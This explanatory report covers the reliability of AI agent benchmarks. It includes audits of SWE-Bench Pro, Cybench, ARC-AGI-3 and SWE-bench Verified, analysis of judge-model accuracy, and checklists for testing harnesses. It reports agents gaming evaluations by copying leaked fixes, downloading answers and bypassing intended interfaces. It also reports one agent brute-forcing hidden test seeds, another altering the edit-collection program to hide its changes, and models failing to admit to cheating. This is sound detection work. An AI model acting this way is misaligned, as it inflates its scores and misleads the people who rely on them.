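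HackDetect, a method from Shao and colleagues, looks for a chain of exposure, use and credit: the benchmark made a shortcut available, the agent used it, and the grader rewarded the result. It doesn't require intent. It clears an agent that opens a hidden answer file but doesn't use it, and one that copies wrong answers and gets no marks. The empty submission that earned full credit on WildClawBench counts as a false score even though the agent used no shortcut, because the fault was entirely in the scoring.

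One of their examples is a task on the AutoLab benchmark to find the shortest possible sorting procedure of a certain kind. The best known answer, with 60 comparisons, is public. The agent submitted it without searching for a procedure itself and received full marks. This broke no rule, and an engineer at work would do the same. The score is false only because the benchmark was supposed to measure the ability to discover such procedures.

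The rate of illegitimate passes can depend more on the definition used than on the model tested. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, Luo and colleagues found violations on 2 of the 104 tasks that GPT-5.1 Codex had passed. They judged another 29 passes unearned but found no evidence of deliberate exploitation in them. The rate is therefore 2% as a measure of the model's conduct and 30% as a measure of how much of its score was unearned.

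### SWE-Bench Pro from one model to the next

In Scale AI's audit, violation rates were highest on SWE-Bench Pro. Most violations involved the fault IQuest-Coder had used, a project history that still contained the real fix. Luo and colleagues compared models from one developer using only tasks that all the displayed models had passed, apart from the two newest models, which had passed fewer.

| Model | Tasks attempted | Tasks passed | Passed tasks with a violation | Violation rate on the tasks compared |
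|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 66 | 22 | 24% of 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 73% of 49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 11% of 36 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 2 | 2% of 104 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 | 68% of 104 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 | 0% of 96 |

The rise in violations from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 may be even larger than it looks. A task counts as a violation if any passing attempt at it contains one, and Opus 4.7 had three attempts per task while Fable 5 had only one.

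The later fall is partly a selection effect. If a model stops copying a fix and then can't solve the task, that task is left out of the calculation, which includes only passes. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had copied a fix on 12 of those 13. On the 36 tasks that both passed, Fable 5 copied a fix on 67%, so selection accounts for about 7 points of the 62-point drop.

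Fable 5.1's raw pass rate was 51% and Fable 5's was 74%, which makes the newer model look worse. Excluding passes with violations leaves Fable 5.1 with 32 and Fable 5 with 13. The raw comparison is therefore useless, but the clean counts do not settle which model is the better programmer, because Fable 5 might have solved more of the tasks honestly if it had been unable to access the answers.

Luo and colleagues warn against crediting the fall to improvements in the models' behavior, because they collected existing runs in which the settings for network access and project history varied. If someone had blocked access to the history before running GPT-6 Astra, the rate would have fallen even if the model was just as prone to violations. Even if the settings had been identical, zero violations in 96 tasks is compatible with a true rate of almost 4%.

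Two perfect scores in the table also need an explanation. GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol, models from different generations, each passed all 104 tasks. Cheating can't explain GPT-5.1 Codex's score, since Luo and colleagues judged most of its passes legitimate. Most likely, the sample contained only tasks that both models were already known to have passed. If so, the rates apply only to those tasks and not to the whole benchmark.

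SWE-Bench Pro was also unusual. On the other four benchmarks in the audit, no model's violation rate was above 13%.

### How far unearned passes raise a score

The simplest correction is to count every unearned pass as a failure. Kouremetis and colleagues do this and conclude that cheating multiplied GPT-5.4's score by five, because only two of its ten passes were clean when it had no instruction to work legitimately. That assumes it could not have solved the other eight puzzles legitimately, but when told to do so, it passed 11 puzzles, nine cleanly. With the same instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 19 passes, eight of them clean, to 20 clean passes.

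Excluding Grok 4.20, the models passed 42.4% of runs when given no instruction, but only 26.9% without cheating, which suggests that cheating added more than 15 points. With the milder instruction, they passed 36.0% without cheating, and compared with that rate, the inflation was about 6 points. Many of these agents looked up answers to puzzles they could have solved. IQuest-Coder's score had also fallen by much less than the amount of copying implied.

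Shao and colleagues measure the inflation by comparing scores with and without the shortcut. They had a sound comparison in only five cases, where the gap ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale of 0 to 1. In one constructed test, a program had to work out which variables in a dataset cause which others, but the benchmark always listed causes before their effects. A method that assumed this order scored 0.639, and 0.018 without the assumption. On Frontier Science, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others 0.403. These are severe cases chosen because a comparison existed, so their average would not be a good estimate of the inflation in a typical benchmark.

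Blocking the shortcut and running the task again gives the best evidence, though it takes more work. Luo and colleagues did this for a task in which agents had to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot. Three models had passed by downloading the description. With the network blocked, each model tried three more times, and only one of the nine attempts passed.

Audits sometimes find very little to correct, as on *OWE-Bench*, where cancelling eight scores changed no ranking. *OWE-Bench* reports cheating attempts in 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%), with the highest rate, 5.3%, for Gemini 4 Argon. Agents rarely gained anything from these attempts, and no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. GPT-6.1 Sol tried by brute force to recover the random seeds behind the hidden tests, and failed. A model called Inkling tried to hide some of its edits by altering the program that collects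 an agent's changes, but the grader used its own clean copy of that program.

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, found a larger effect on a 1,260-task browser benchmark. They were using an automated search to improve the scaffold around a fixed model, GPT-5.5. The agent controlled the browser by writing code, so it could bypass the buttons and forms and change an application's data directly. With the original scaffold it passed 53.0% of the tasks, but only 43.5% after they audited the passes and rejected those that used such methods. With the improved scaffold the figures were 94.4% and 93.0%. The audit therefore increased the measured improvement from 41 points to almost 50.

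### The reliability of judging models

All these rates depend on language models, which make mistakes. Shao and colleagues compared HackDetect's labels with human labels on 53 Frontier Science traces. HackDetect flagged 29 of the 38 runs in which the agent had copied from the source paper, a recall of 0.76. Of the 31 runs it flagged, 29 were correct, a precision of 0.94. If those rates held for all 494 passing runs on that benchmark, the agent would have copied in about 82% of them, instead of the reported 67%.

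The 0.94 would not carry over to a benchmark where copying is rare. HackDetect wrongly flagged two of the 12 runs (17%) in which the agent had done the work itself. At the same error rates, in an audit of 1,000 runs with ten false passes, it would catch about eight of the false passes and wrongly flag about 165 legitimate runs. The false-alarm rate can't be that high everywhere, since Shao and colleagues confirmed no false scores in 820 traces from five other benchmarks. But evaluators need to measure the rate on each benchmark, and 12 legitimate runs are too few for that.

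*DarwinX* describes a review of 370 successful runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 that flagged two. In one, the agent had read the answer in a document that came with the task, which was a real shortcut. In the other, it had made an investment portfolio calculation much faster by rewriting it in C, a faster programming language. The tests compared the new program with a protected original on random inputs, so stored answers could not have passed, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the speedup was genuine. Half of the flags were wrong, but two runs are few enough to check by hand.

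Scale AI's check on its own judges looks alarming at first. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs and agreed on 34 of them, or 87.2%, about whether the pass was legitimate. Cohen's kappa compares such agreement with what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and here it was only 0.25:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.872 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828) ≈ 0.25

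Kappa was low mostly because nearly all the runs fell into one category, which made chance agreement high. Luo and colleagues also report that the same researcher was stricter whenever the two disagreed, and they give the agreement on the three-way label. Only one split fits all these figures, in which both researchers called 33 runs unearned and one legitimate, and only the stricter one called the remaining five unearned.

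The judging models matched the researchers on all 31 runs where the two agreed on the three-way label, but only one of those runs was legitimate. This is a more serious weakness in the sample because it leaves almost no evidence of how often the judges reject legitimate runs. Unearned passes were a small minority in the whole audit, so the researchers must have drawn most of the sample from runs that already looked suspicious. The sample therefore can't show how many unearned passes the judges missed elsewhere.

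Judges are known to miss cheating in long traces. Kouremetis and colleagues read several hundred traces by hand and found that their judge had missed signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, such as a search for the answer file at step 200. They added a program that flags suspicious commands and search terms, had the judge reconsider those passages, and sent the remaining disagreements to a person. They did not measure the accuracy of the whole process. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three models review each transcript alongside the intended solution and rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and a case counts only if the average is at least 5. Averaging reduces the influence of one erratic judge, but it won't help if all three overlook the same thing, as ImpossibleBench's monitors often did on long tasks.

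Asking an agent whether it cheated does not replace reading its transcript. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Many also did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI still has people review the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes.

### Scanning benchmarks or auditing runs

Researchers disagree about whether to search a benchmark for flaws in advance, as BenchJack does, or to audit runs afterwards, as Luo and colleagues do to learn which flaws agents used. The case for searching in advance is that false scores from an exploited flaw may already be public by the time anyone audits the runs.

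Scale AI's own figures support both positions. An audit of GPT-5.1 Codex would have found violations on only 2% of its tasks, which would have suggested that the open project history hardly mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol committed violations on 70 tasks where the earlier model had none, and a scan could have warned of this beforehand. But a scan could not have predicted that the same flaw, if it was still open, would have no measurable effect on GPT-6 Astra's score.

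Scans are therefore more useful for finding what to repair before release, and audits for judging whether a particular score is believable. *OWE-Bench* used both. Before release, its developers told agents to get high scores without doing the work and in some trials let them read the grader's code. After the evaluation, language models read every run and people checked each finding.

Repairs need the same double check. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues blocked the command an agent had used to read the hidden test from the project's history. The old exploit failed when they replayed it, so the repair appeared to work. But the container still held a second copy of the test, and one agent found it in a new round of seven attempts.

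## Perfect scores that were earned, 2026

Treating every perfect score as a fault would have raised many false alarms in 2026, because leading models went from failing almost every task on some benchmarks to completing nearly all of them within months. Saturation is therefore a plausible alternative to the broken-harness explanation. The best-documented case of saturation is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small computer games.

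### ARC-AGI-3

The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of games, on 25 March 2026. Each game is a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, and the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and only games that at least two of them finished were eligible. The four leading models on the leaderboard at launch scored between 0.1% and 0.5%.

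The score depends on how many actions the model takes. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the model completes it in a actions, the model's score for the level is

(h / a)²

A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a small bonus for beating the human figure can make up for a slow level in the same game. No game can contribute more than 100%. A model gets a perfect total only if it finishes every level and is about as efficient as those people overall.

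Several checks make a scoring fault unlikely. ARC Prize ran programs that played at random, which serve the same purpose as a null agent, and required that they complete no level beyond the easy first one within a million moves. It also released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying recorded human moves. Like a reference solution, this program confirms that full marks are attainable, but it also means that a perfect score on the public games proves nothing about a system. Official scores come from 55 other games that ARC Prize keeps private.

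The tested model only returns text naming its next action, so it has no files to alter and can't reach the scoring code. It could still exploit a bug in a game, as the Q\*bert agent did. ARC Prize publishes replays of the runs, which outsiders can search for such exploits.

Three developers reached scores above 97% within about ten weeks. These are some of the entries in ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Developer | ARC-AGI-3 score |
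|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | OpenAI | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 72.44% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | 100.00% |

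Some other models released that autumn still scored low, including Grok 4.7 at 10.05% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%. If the harness had been awarding points by default, these models would probably have received them too. A perfect score was also no longer improbable by November, since GPT-6.2's predecessor had already come within 0.05 points of one.

### What the adapted set-up changed

The jump from 7.78% to 99.95% overstates the improvement in OpenAI's models, because ARC Prize measured the two scores in different ways. GPT-6.2 Astra got its 100% on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. ARC Prize calls the two set-ups harnesses, but they differ in the scaffold around the model, particularly in how much the model can remember.

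OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the difference. In the official set-up, the model lost its private reasoning after every action. It could still see its past moves and its brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them. The set-up also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning between actions and summarised old material instead of losing it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

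ARC Prize's first response was that its official scores leave out such provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September it began reporting both kinds of score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
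|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapted set-up raised the model's score by more than 60 points even with effort set to none, when the model should have had little or no private reasoning to keep. This suggests much of the gain came from a better record of the game, although ARC Prize tested the two changes only together.

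Most of the rise to nearly 100% must have come from the newer model, even allowing for the difference between the public and private games, because GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with the same two settings. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore goes too far in drawing its title's conclusion from the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%. The adapted set-up also contains no advice about how to play. ARC Prize had seen the effect of such advice when it hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games. With one of these scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but stayed at 0% on a third.

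ARC Prize says the standard set-up shows how models compare when they all have the same minimal interface and must decide what to write down. The adapted set-up shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. Both measurements are legitimate, but they rank the leading models differently. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the adapted set-up, while Faisal puts Claude Fable 5.2 ahead on the standard one, at 81.2%. A report that gives only "100% on ARC-AGI-3" leaves out information readers need, even though the score is genuine.

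### How much better than people

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compared a human score of 100% with 0.26% for leading AI. The 100% means that people had solved every game, not that anyone had solved them all with perfect efficiency. OpenAI estimates from the recorded games that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public set. At maximum effort on the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That margin helps explain how a model could get a perfect score without playing every level well.

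The replays also show that GPT-6 Astra wrote compact notes on where objects were, which cell operated which mechanism, and which moves remained. These notes are good evidence that it had worked out the rules of the games. Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, calls the results impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but says the key question is how robust the ability is. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that the model has general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

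The last fraction of a point means very little. ARC Prize runs each configuration once and does not average the results, and GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% was the best of six adapted runs whose mean was 98.3%. With 55 games, failing one completely lowers the score by 1.8 points, so 98.3% and 100% differ by about one game. The twelve runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each, exceeding the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. If ARC Prize held earlier models to that limit, they may have had less opportunity to explore.

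### Competition mathematics

Developers have also reported perfect scores in competition mathematics. According to OpenAI, for example, GPT-5.2 scored 100% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. The two versions of the exam have 30 questions in total, so a perfect score is much less surprising than on a benchmark with 500 tasks. If a system had a 99% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, it would get all 30 right about 74% of the time. With a 95% chance, it would do so about 21% of the time.

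Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so the grader is unlikely to make mistakes, and a program that always returns the same number would get almost no credit. The contest has new questions every year, and they soon appear online with their answers, so a score on a new exam is better evidence than a score on an old one.

Results outside the contests make the scores more believable. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, and Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Neither problem had a known solution, so neither result could have come from a leaked one. These results don't rule out contamination in a particular AIME run, but they remove the main reason to think a perfect score was beyond the models' ability.

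### Whether Cybench was saturated

The evidence is less clear for Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated Cybench. Anthropic used 35 of the 40 hacking puzzles because of infrastructure constraints. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's later report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives per-attempt success rates of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had 30 attempts at each puzzle, or 1,050 in total, so a rate that rounds to 100% allows at most five failures.

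Kouremetis and colleagues got lower figures for Opus 4.6 in their runs on 23 of the puzzles:

| Instruction about cheating | Passes out of 23 | Passes without signs of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 |
| Solve it legitimately | 17 | 12 |
| Cheating means failure | 18 | 17 |

Even counting every cheated pass, the model solved at most 87% of the puzzles, so cheating alone does not explain the difference from Anthropic's 100%. Something else in the set-up must have mattered, perhaps the 30-minute limit, the scaffold or the choice of puzzles. The benchmark was not saturated under these conditions, since the 22 models passed between 0 and 20 of the puzzles.

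The cheating rates that Dreadnode and the US government found do not settle the question either, because neither group examined Anthropic's own runs. The steady rise from 89% to 100% could come from models getting better at hacking or at finding published solutions. To tell which, someone would need to read Anthropic's transcripts or repeat the runs without a network connection.

Anthropic did something similar for BrowseComp, a test of finding facts on the web. According to its report on Opus 4.6, an improved check flagged 11 answers that the model had reached in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still answered eight correctly. The score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. A similar check and rerun would make the claim about Cybench much stronger.

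Some outside evidence supports GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on another security test, ExploitBench. The software developer Simon Willison reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% on it. Astra also beat Sol on the harder ExploitGym, 42.4% to 30.3%, so its progress was not limited to ExploitBench.

### Tests that demanded unstated details

A perfect score on SWE-bench Verified would count against the system that got it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

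The main fault was that the tests rejected correct work. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation that the description did not specify. One task was to make a code-analysis tool read a kind of annotation, but its tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description. A programmer who fixed the problem with a differently named function would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three. A further 5.1% had other problems. *UTBoost* had found the opposite fault in the same benchmark, where weak tests passed incorrect patches.

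The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, and amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%. A model that failed all of these and solved the rest without cheating would score 83.6%. This ceiling is approximate because OpenAI describes the faulty problems as extremely difficult or impossible, and a model may sometimes guess a missing detail from the style of the surrounding code. But the best published score was already 80.9%, and a score far above 84% would be hard to explain by programming skill alone.

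OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. These tasks account for 6.2 points on the full benchmark, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. In one of them, from the Django project, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for. The model's reasoning included this parameter and roughly when Django introduced it, which the model had apparently learned from its training data.

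To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. Because GPT-5 had the reference solution and the tests, a judging model checked the most serious-looking cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models reproduced details of a real fix or task description, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores.

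### A climb past the ceiling

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. Meanwhile, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

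Some of these faults don't lower the highest score an honest solver could get, because the tests were too weak and passed incomplete work. The agents found weak tests in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers found them in 9.4%. Excluding those tasks, about 23 to 25% of the total demanded unstated details or misled the model, so an honest solver that failed all of these and passed the rest would score about 75 to 77%. The best score is several points higher. Models may have inferred some of the missing details, but Scale AI's audit had also found models copying fixes from the project history on this benchmark.

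A steady climb in scores is weak evidence that they were earned if better models are also better at exploiting a loophole in the benchmark. The climb on ARC-AGI-3 is stronger evidence because the models had no answer files or search engine to exploit. On the coding benchmarks, the faulty tasks are more informative than the overall trend. A system without access to the answers should fail most of them, so one that solves them as often as the sound tasks has probably seen the answers.

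### Fresh tasks

Hidden test questions can still resemble material a model was trained on. ARC Prize believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on material resembling its two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Those puzzles use numbers to represent colours, and in a test, Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers to the right colours although its prompt had not explained the code. A developer could also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions and train on them. The private set would then contain little that differed from the training data. ARC Prize therefore deliberately made the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones.

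Testing a commercial model still means sending the private games to its developer's servers. ARC Prize requires developers not to keep the data, but acknowledges that some could leak over time. It watches for a narrowing gap between public and private scores, which could be a sign of a leak. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize describes the private games as harder in its technical paper but the public ones as harder in its testing policy. GPT-5.6 Sol's standard scores were 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones, which fits the paper's account. The gap is also of little use for detecting leaks once a model scores nearly 100% on both sets.

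A third set of 55 games, which ARC Prize guards more closely and uses for a contest, offers a partial check. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won this year's contest with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline. The team built its system for these games, so the result is weak evidence of general intelligence, but it shows that a program can do well on them without sending them to an outside developer's servers. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, but that benchmark will test the invention of new ideas, so it won't be a new version of the test on which GPT-6.2 scored 100%.

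## How to check a harness and flag a suspicious result

A benchmark's developers can find many scoring faults before testing any models by running agents whose correct score they know. Most of these runs take little time or compute because they don't need a language model. Checking takes longer once the benchmark is open, because someone has to decide which results look wrong, read traces, and sometimes repeat the whole evaluation.

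### Test agents to run before release

Developers should run the test agents in roughly this order, since the later ones take more work and an early fault can spoil their results.

| Test agent | What it submits | Correct score | What any other score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null agent | Nothing, or the same empty answer every time | Zero, or the lowest possible mark, on every task | The grader pays for a missing answer |
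| Random agent | Valid answers or actions picked at random | The chance rate, calculated beforehand | Guessing is easier or harder than the developers thought |
| Reference solution | The benchmark's own answer | Full marks on every task, every time | The environment is broken or the grader rejects correct work |
| Sabotaged solution | The reference solution with one required part corrupted | A fail for each corruption | The grader doesn't check that part |
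| Exploit-seeking agent | Whatever might earn credit without the work | No more than the null agent | The task has a shortcut |

A random agent's score varies between runs, so the check should allow a margin around the chance rate. On 200 four-option questions, a random agent should average 25%, and 95% of its runs should score between about 19% and 31%. If the agent starts with a working solution, the check needs two null agents, one that submits nothing and one that submits the starting solution unchanged. The build checks for *OWE-Bench* confirm that the first gets the lowest mark and that the second gets the expected baseline score on the specified hardware.

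One successful run of the reference solution is not enough if the task contains anything random. In *ContractBench* (2026), whose tasks involve calls to web services with time and rate limits, each of the 33 reference solutions had to pass under ten random seeds. Otherwise, the failures of a task that breaks one time in ten would look like occasional mistakes by the model. A passing check can also go out of date. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of bug-fixing conversations, stores a fingerprint of the grading protocol and the container image with each task's result, and treats the check as stale if either changes. A similar fingerprint on each published score would have shown that IQuestLab was using outdated test environments.

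A grader that checks only whether an output file exists is nearly useless, yet it will correctly fail the null agent and pass the reference solution. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) therefore describe a third test in *APIFlow-Bench*, their benchmark of long sequences of web-service calls. They corrupt each piece of evidence that the grader is supposed to check, one at a time, and require the grader to return a fail each time.

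Even after these tests, a reviewer who attacked the finished grader found six faults. Four let an agent pass without doing the intended work. In one, an agent could read a value before the publishing step that was supposed to produce it. The other two faults rejected correct answers, for instance because the grader expected success code 200 when the correct call returned 201. A tester looking for exploits should therefore also try to get correct work marked wrong. The reviewer made only one pass, so the grader may have had other faults.

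A grader can also overwrite the state it is meant to check. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a grader that ran the reference solution in the agent's environment to find the correct final state, and never undid the changes. If the harness scored an attempt after the session had ended, it read the reference solution's state instead of the agent's. A null agent scored at that point would presumably pass, so developers should run one through every scoring path, including late and repeated scoring.

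### Keep the grader apart and count every task

The grader and the answers should be outside the agent's machine from the start, because patches to a shared container have mostly failed. Wang and colleagues also recommend copying the agent's files out before inspecting them, making tests and scoring scripts read-only, and confirming that the scripts are unchanged before running them. The agent should not have administrator rights or control of the container software.

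They also advise limiting the network to the sites a task needs. For tasks that involve research, *OWE-Bench* lets agents search a copy of the web dated 1 October 2026 but doesn't let them download packages, code or data. Because the copy is fixed, models tested at different times search the same pages.

Crashed and refused tasks need to stay in the total, or at least be reported. When Wan and colleagues tested one model, a safety filter declined 87.8% of its runs. The model passed 90.9% of the rest, or about 11% of all runs. They left it out of the ranking and published both percentages. When Claude Fable 5.1 refused a task in a conversation, Wu and colleagues counted the task as unresolved and said so beside the score. I would count refusals as failures when measuring what a customer would get, and leave the model unranked when measuring what it can do.

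Harness errors can also be concentrated in one model's runs, which an overall error count does not show. Of the 44,365 runs that Wan and colleagues planned, only 22 did not finish cleanly, but at least 18 of those were from one model, Qwen3.7-plus. Even so, they could change that model's score by no more than about one point.

### Two checklists compared

The checklist by Zhu and colleagues has 43 items: 10 on task set-up, 20 on grading and 13 on reporting. A benchmark needs only the grading items that fit its method. The Agent-Eval Checklist, by Wang and colleagues, has 30 yes-or-no questions on isolation, handling of the agent's output, judging models, scoring, evaluation logic, permissions and adversarial testing.

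| Subject | Agent-Eval Checklist | Zhu and colleagues' checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of agent and grader | Six questions | One item on hiding the answers, one on clearing leftover data |
| Null agent | Must score zero on every task | Publish its score |
| Reference solution | Nothing | An automatic solver should complete the tasks |
| Quality of code tests | Nothing on how thorough they are | Seven items, including coverage and edge cases |
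| Judging models | Five questions, mostly on text that could sway the judge | Evidence of accuracy, and resistance to manipulation |
| Failures during a run | Keep crashed tasks in the total | Detect unavailable services and stop the evaluation |
| Statistics and known flaws | Nothing | Uncertainty, comparison scores and the effect of each flaw |

The Agent-Eval Checklist is essentially a security review, so a benchmark of only impossible tasks could satisfy all 30 questions. The other checklist would expose that problem but is weaker against attacks. For example, none of its ten items on task set-up specifically covers code that reaches the grader inside the agent's own patch, which is the route BenchJack used on SWE-bench Verified.

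Yes-or-no answers also depend on the person giving them. Zhu and colleagues marked WebArena down on the item about implementation vulnerabilities because a null agent passed a few tasks, but they did not mark down τ-bench, where a null agent passed far more. The null agent's measured score is more useful than either mark. A team could reasonably use the Agent-Eval questions for its harness and the other list for its tasks and its report.

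### Signs that a result needs review

After a run, evaluators can look for these signs automatically. Each one also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Possible fault | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A score above the ceiling | Leaked answers or an altered grader | The ceiling estimate is too low |
| A weak model matches a strong one | A shortcut that both can use | Saturation, or special training for this kind of task |
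| A sudden jump | A change in the harness, tools or network access | A real improvement, as on ARC-AGI-3 |
| A high score in very little time or very few steps | A stored answer or an early exit | An efficient method |
| No variation between repeats | A constant output or a cached result | Easy tasks, or a model set to give the same answer each time |
| Success on items with known faults | The system has seen the key or the tests | It guessed the missing detail from context |
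| Success on hard tasks and failure on easy ones | A shortcut in the hard tasks | Wrong difficulty labels |
| Much better results on visible cases than on hidden ones | A solution fitted to the visible cases | Hidden cases that are harder by design |

Evaluators should set the thresholds from honest runs, because task descriptions can be misleading. Some tasks in Wan and colleagues' benchmark chain together 20 subtasks, but successful runs on the chains they considered sound took a median of 14 calls. Such a run might look too short, but agents can often reach the final goal without repeating every earlier step.

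Strong models' results normally vary little between attempts at the same task. In the same study, each model attempted every task five times. For the leading models, the share of tasks passed on all five attempts was 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average pass rate, compared with 26.3 points for GPT-5.4 mini. Identical verdicts on easy tasks are therefore weak evidence of a stored answer, while identical files or replies on difficult, open-ended tasks are much stronger evidence.

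Checking for the last sign in the table requires a benchmark that scores the same work on both visible and hidden cases. On *OWE-Bench*, models scored an average of 18 points higher on the cases they could see than on the hidden ones. Gemini 4 Argon's gap was 35 points, and on visible cases alone it would have ranked fifth instead of eighth. That gap is a good reason to read the model's traces, but it doesn't prove cheating, because an agent can fit its work too closely to the examples without breaking a rule.

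### A row of zeros

Implausibly low results need the same attention. Wan and colleagues tested 19 models five times each on 226 chains of subtasks, and 18 chains had no passes. They write that such a row of zeros "must be diagnosed before it is interpreted".

A reference solution passes the grader for all 18 tasks, so they are possible. But the grader checks intermediate steps that the shortened instructions don't mention, so an agent could do everything it was told and still fail. The chains may also be too hard for current models, and Wan and colleagues don't settle the question.

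The 95 failures on each chain are weaker evidence than they look, because attempts by one model tend to fail together. Treating the 19 models as the independent units, the highest success rate still compatible with no passes, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/19) ≈ 14.6%

where success means that a model passes at least once in five attempts. The models come from only about seven separate training pipelines, and with seven units the limit rises to 34.8%.

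To diagnose a row of zeros, an evaluator should run the reference solution, compare every check with the instructions, and read the end of several failed traces. Rows with one or two passes are worth checking too, because Wan and colleagues found the same kind of unstated requirement in another chain that had passed once in 95 attempts.

Including the 18 zeros lowered the overall pass rate on chains from 83.7% to 77.0%. Two of the three longest chains about authentication had no passes, and the third passed 17.9% of the time. Their average of 6% would have made agents look almost unable to log in. Wan and colleagues report results with and without the zeros, and have left the tasks unchanged so that others can reproduce the original scores.

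### A worked audit

Suppose a benchmark has 200 coding tasks, eight of which have tests that demand details missing from the instructions. The highest score a model should be able to reach is therefore about 96%. A mid-sized model scores 97%, passing 194 tasks, including seven of the eight faulty ones. Its predecessor scored 71%, and the previous leader scored 88%. These numbers are invented, but the order of work would suit most coding benchmarks.

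1. **Save the evidence.** The evaluators keep the traces, submissions, test logs, container images and exact harness version, because the next steps will change the harness.
2. **Repeat the cheap tests.** On that same version the null agent passes nothing and the reference solution passes all 200 tasks. The harness is not simply awarding points by default, so any fault depends on something the model did or knew.
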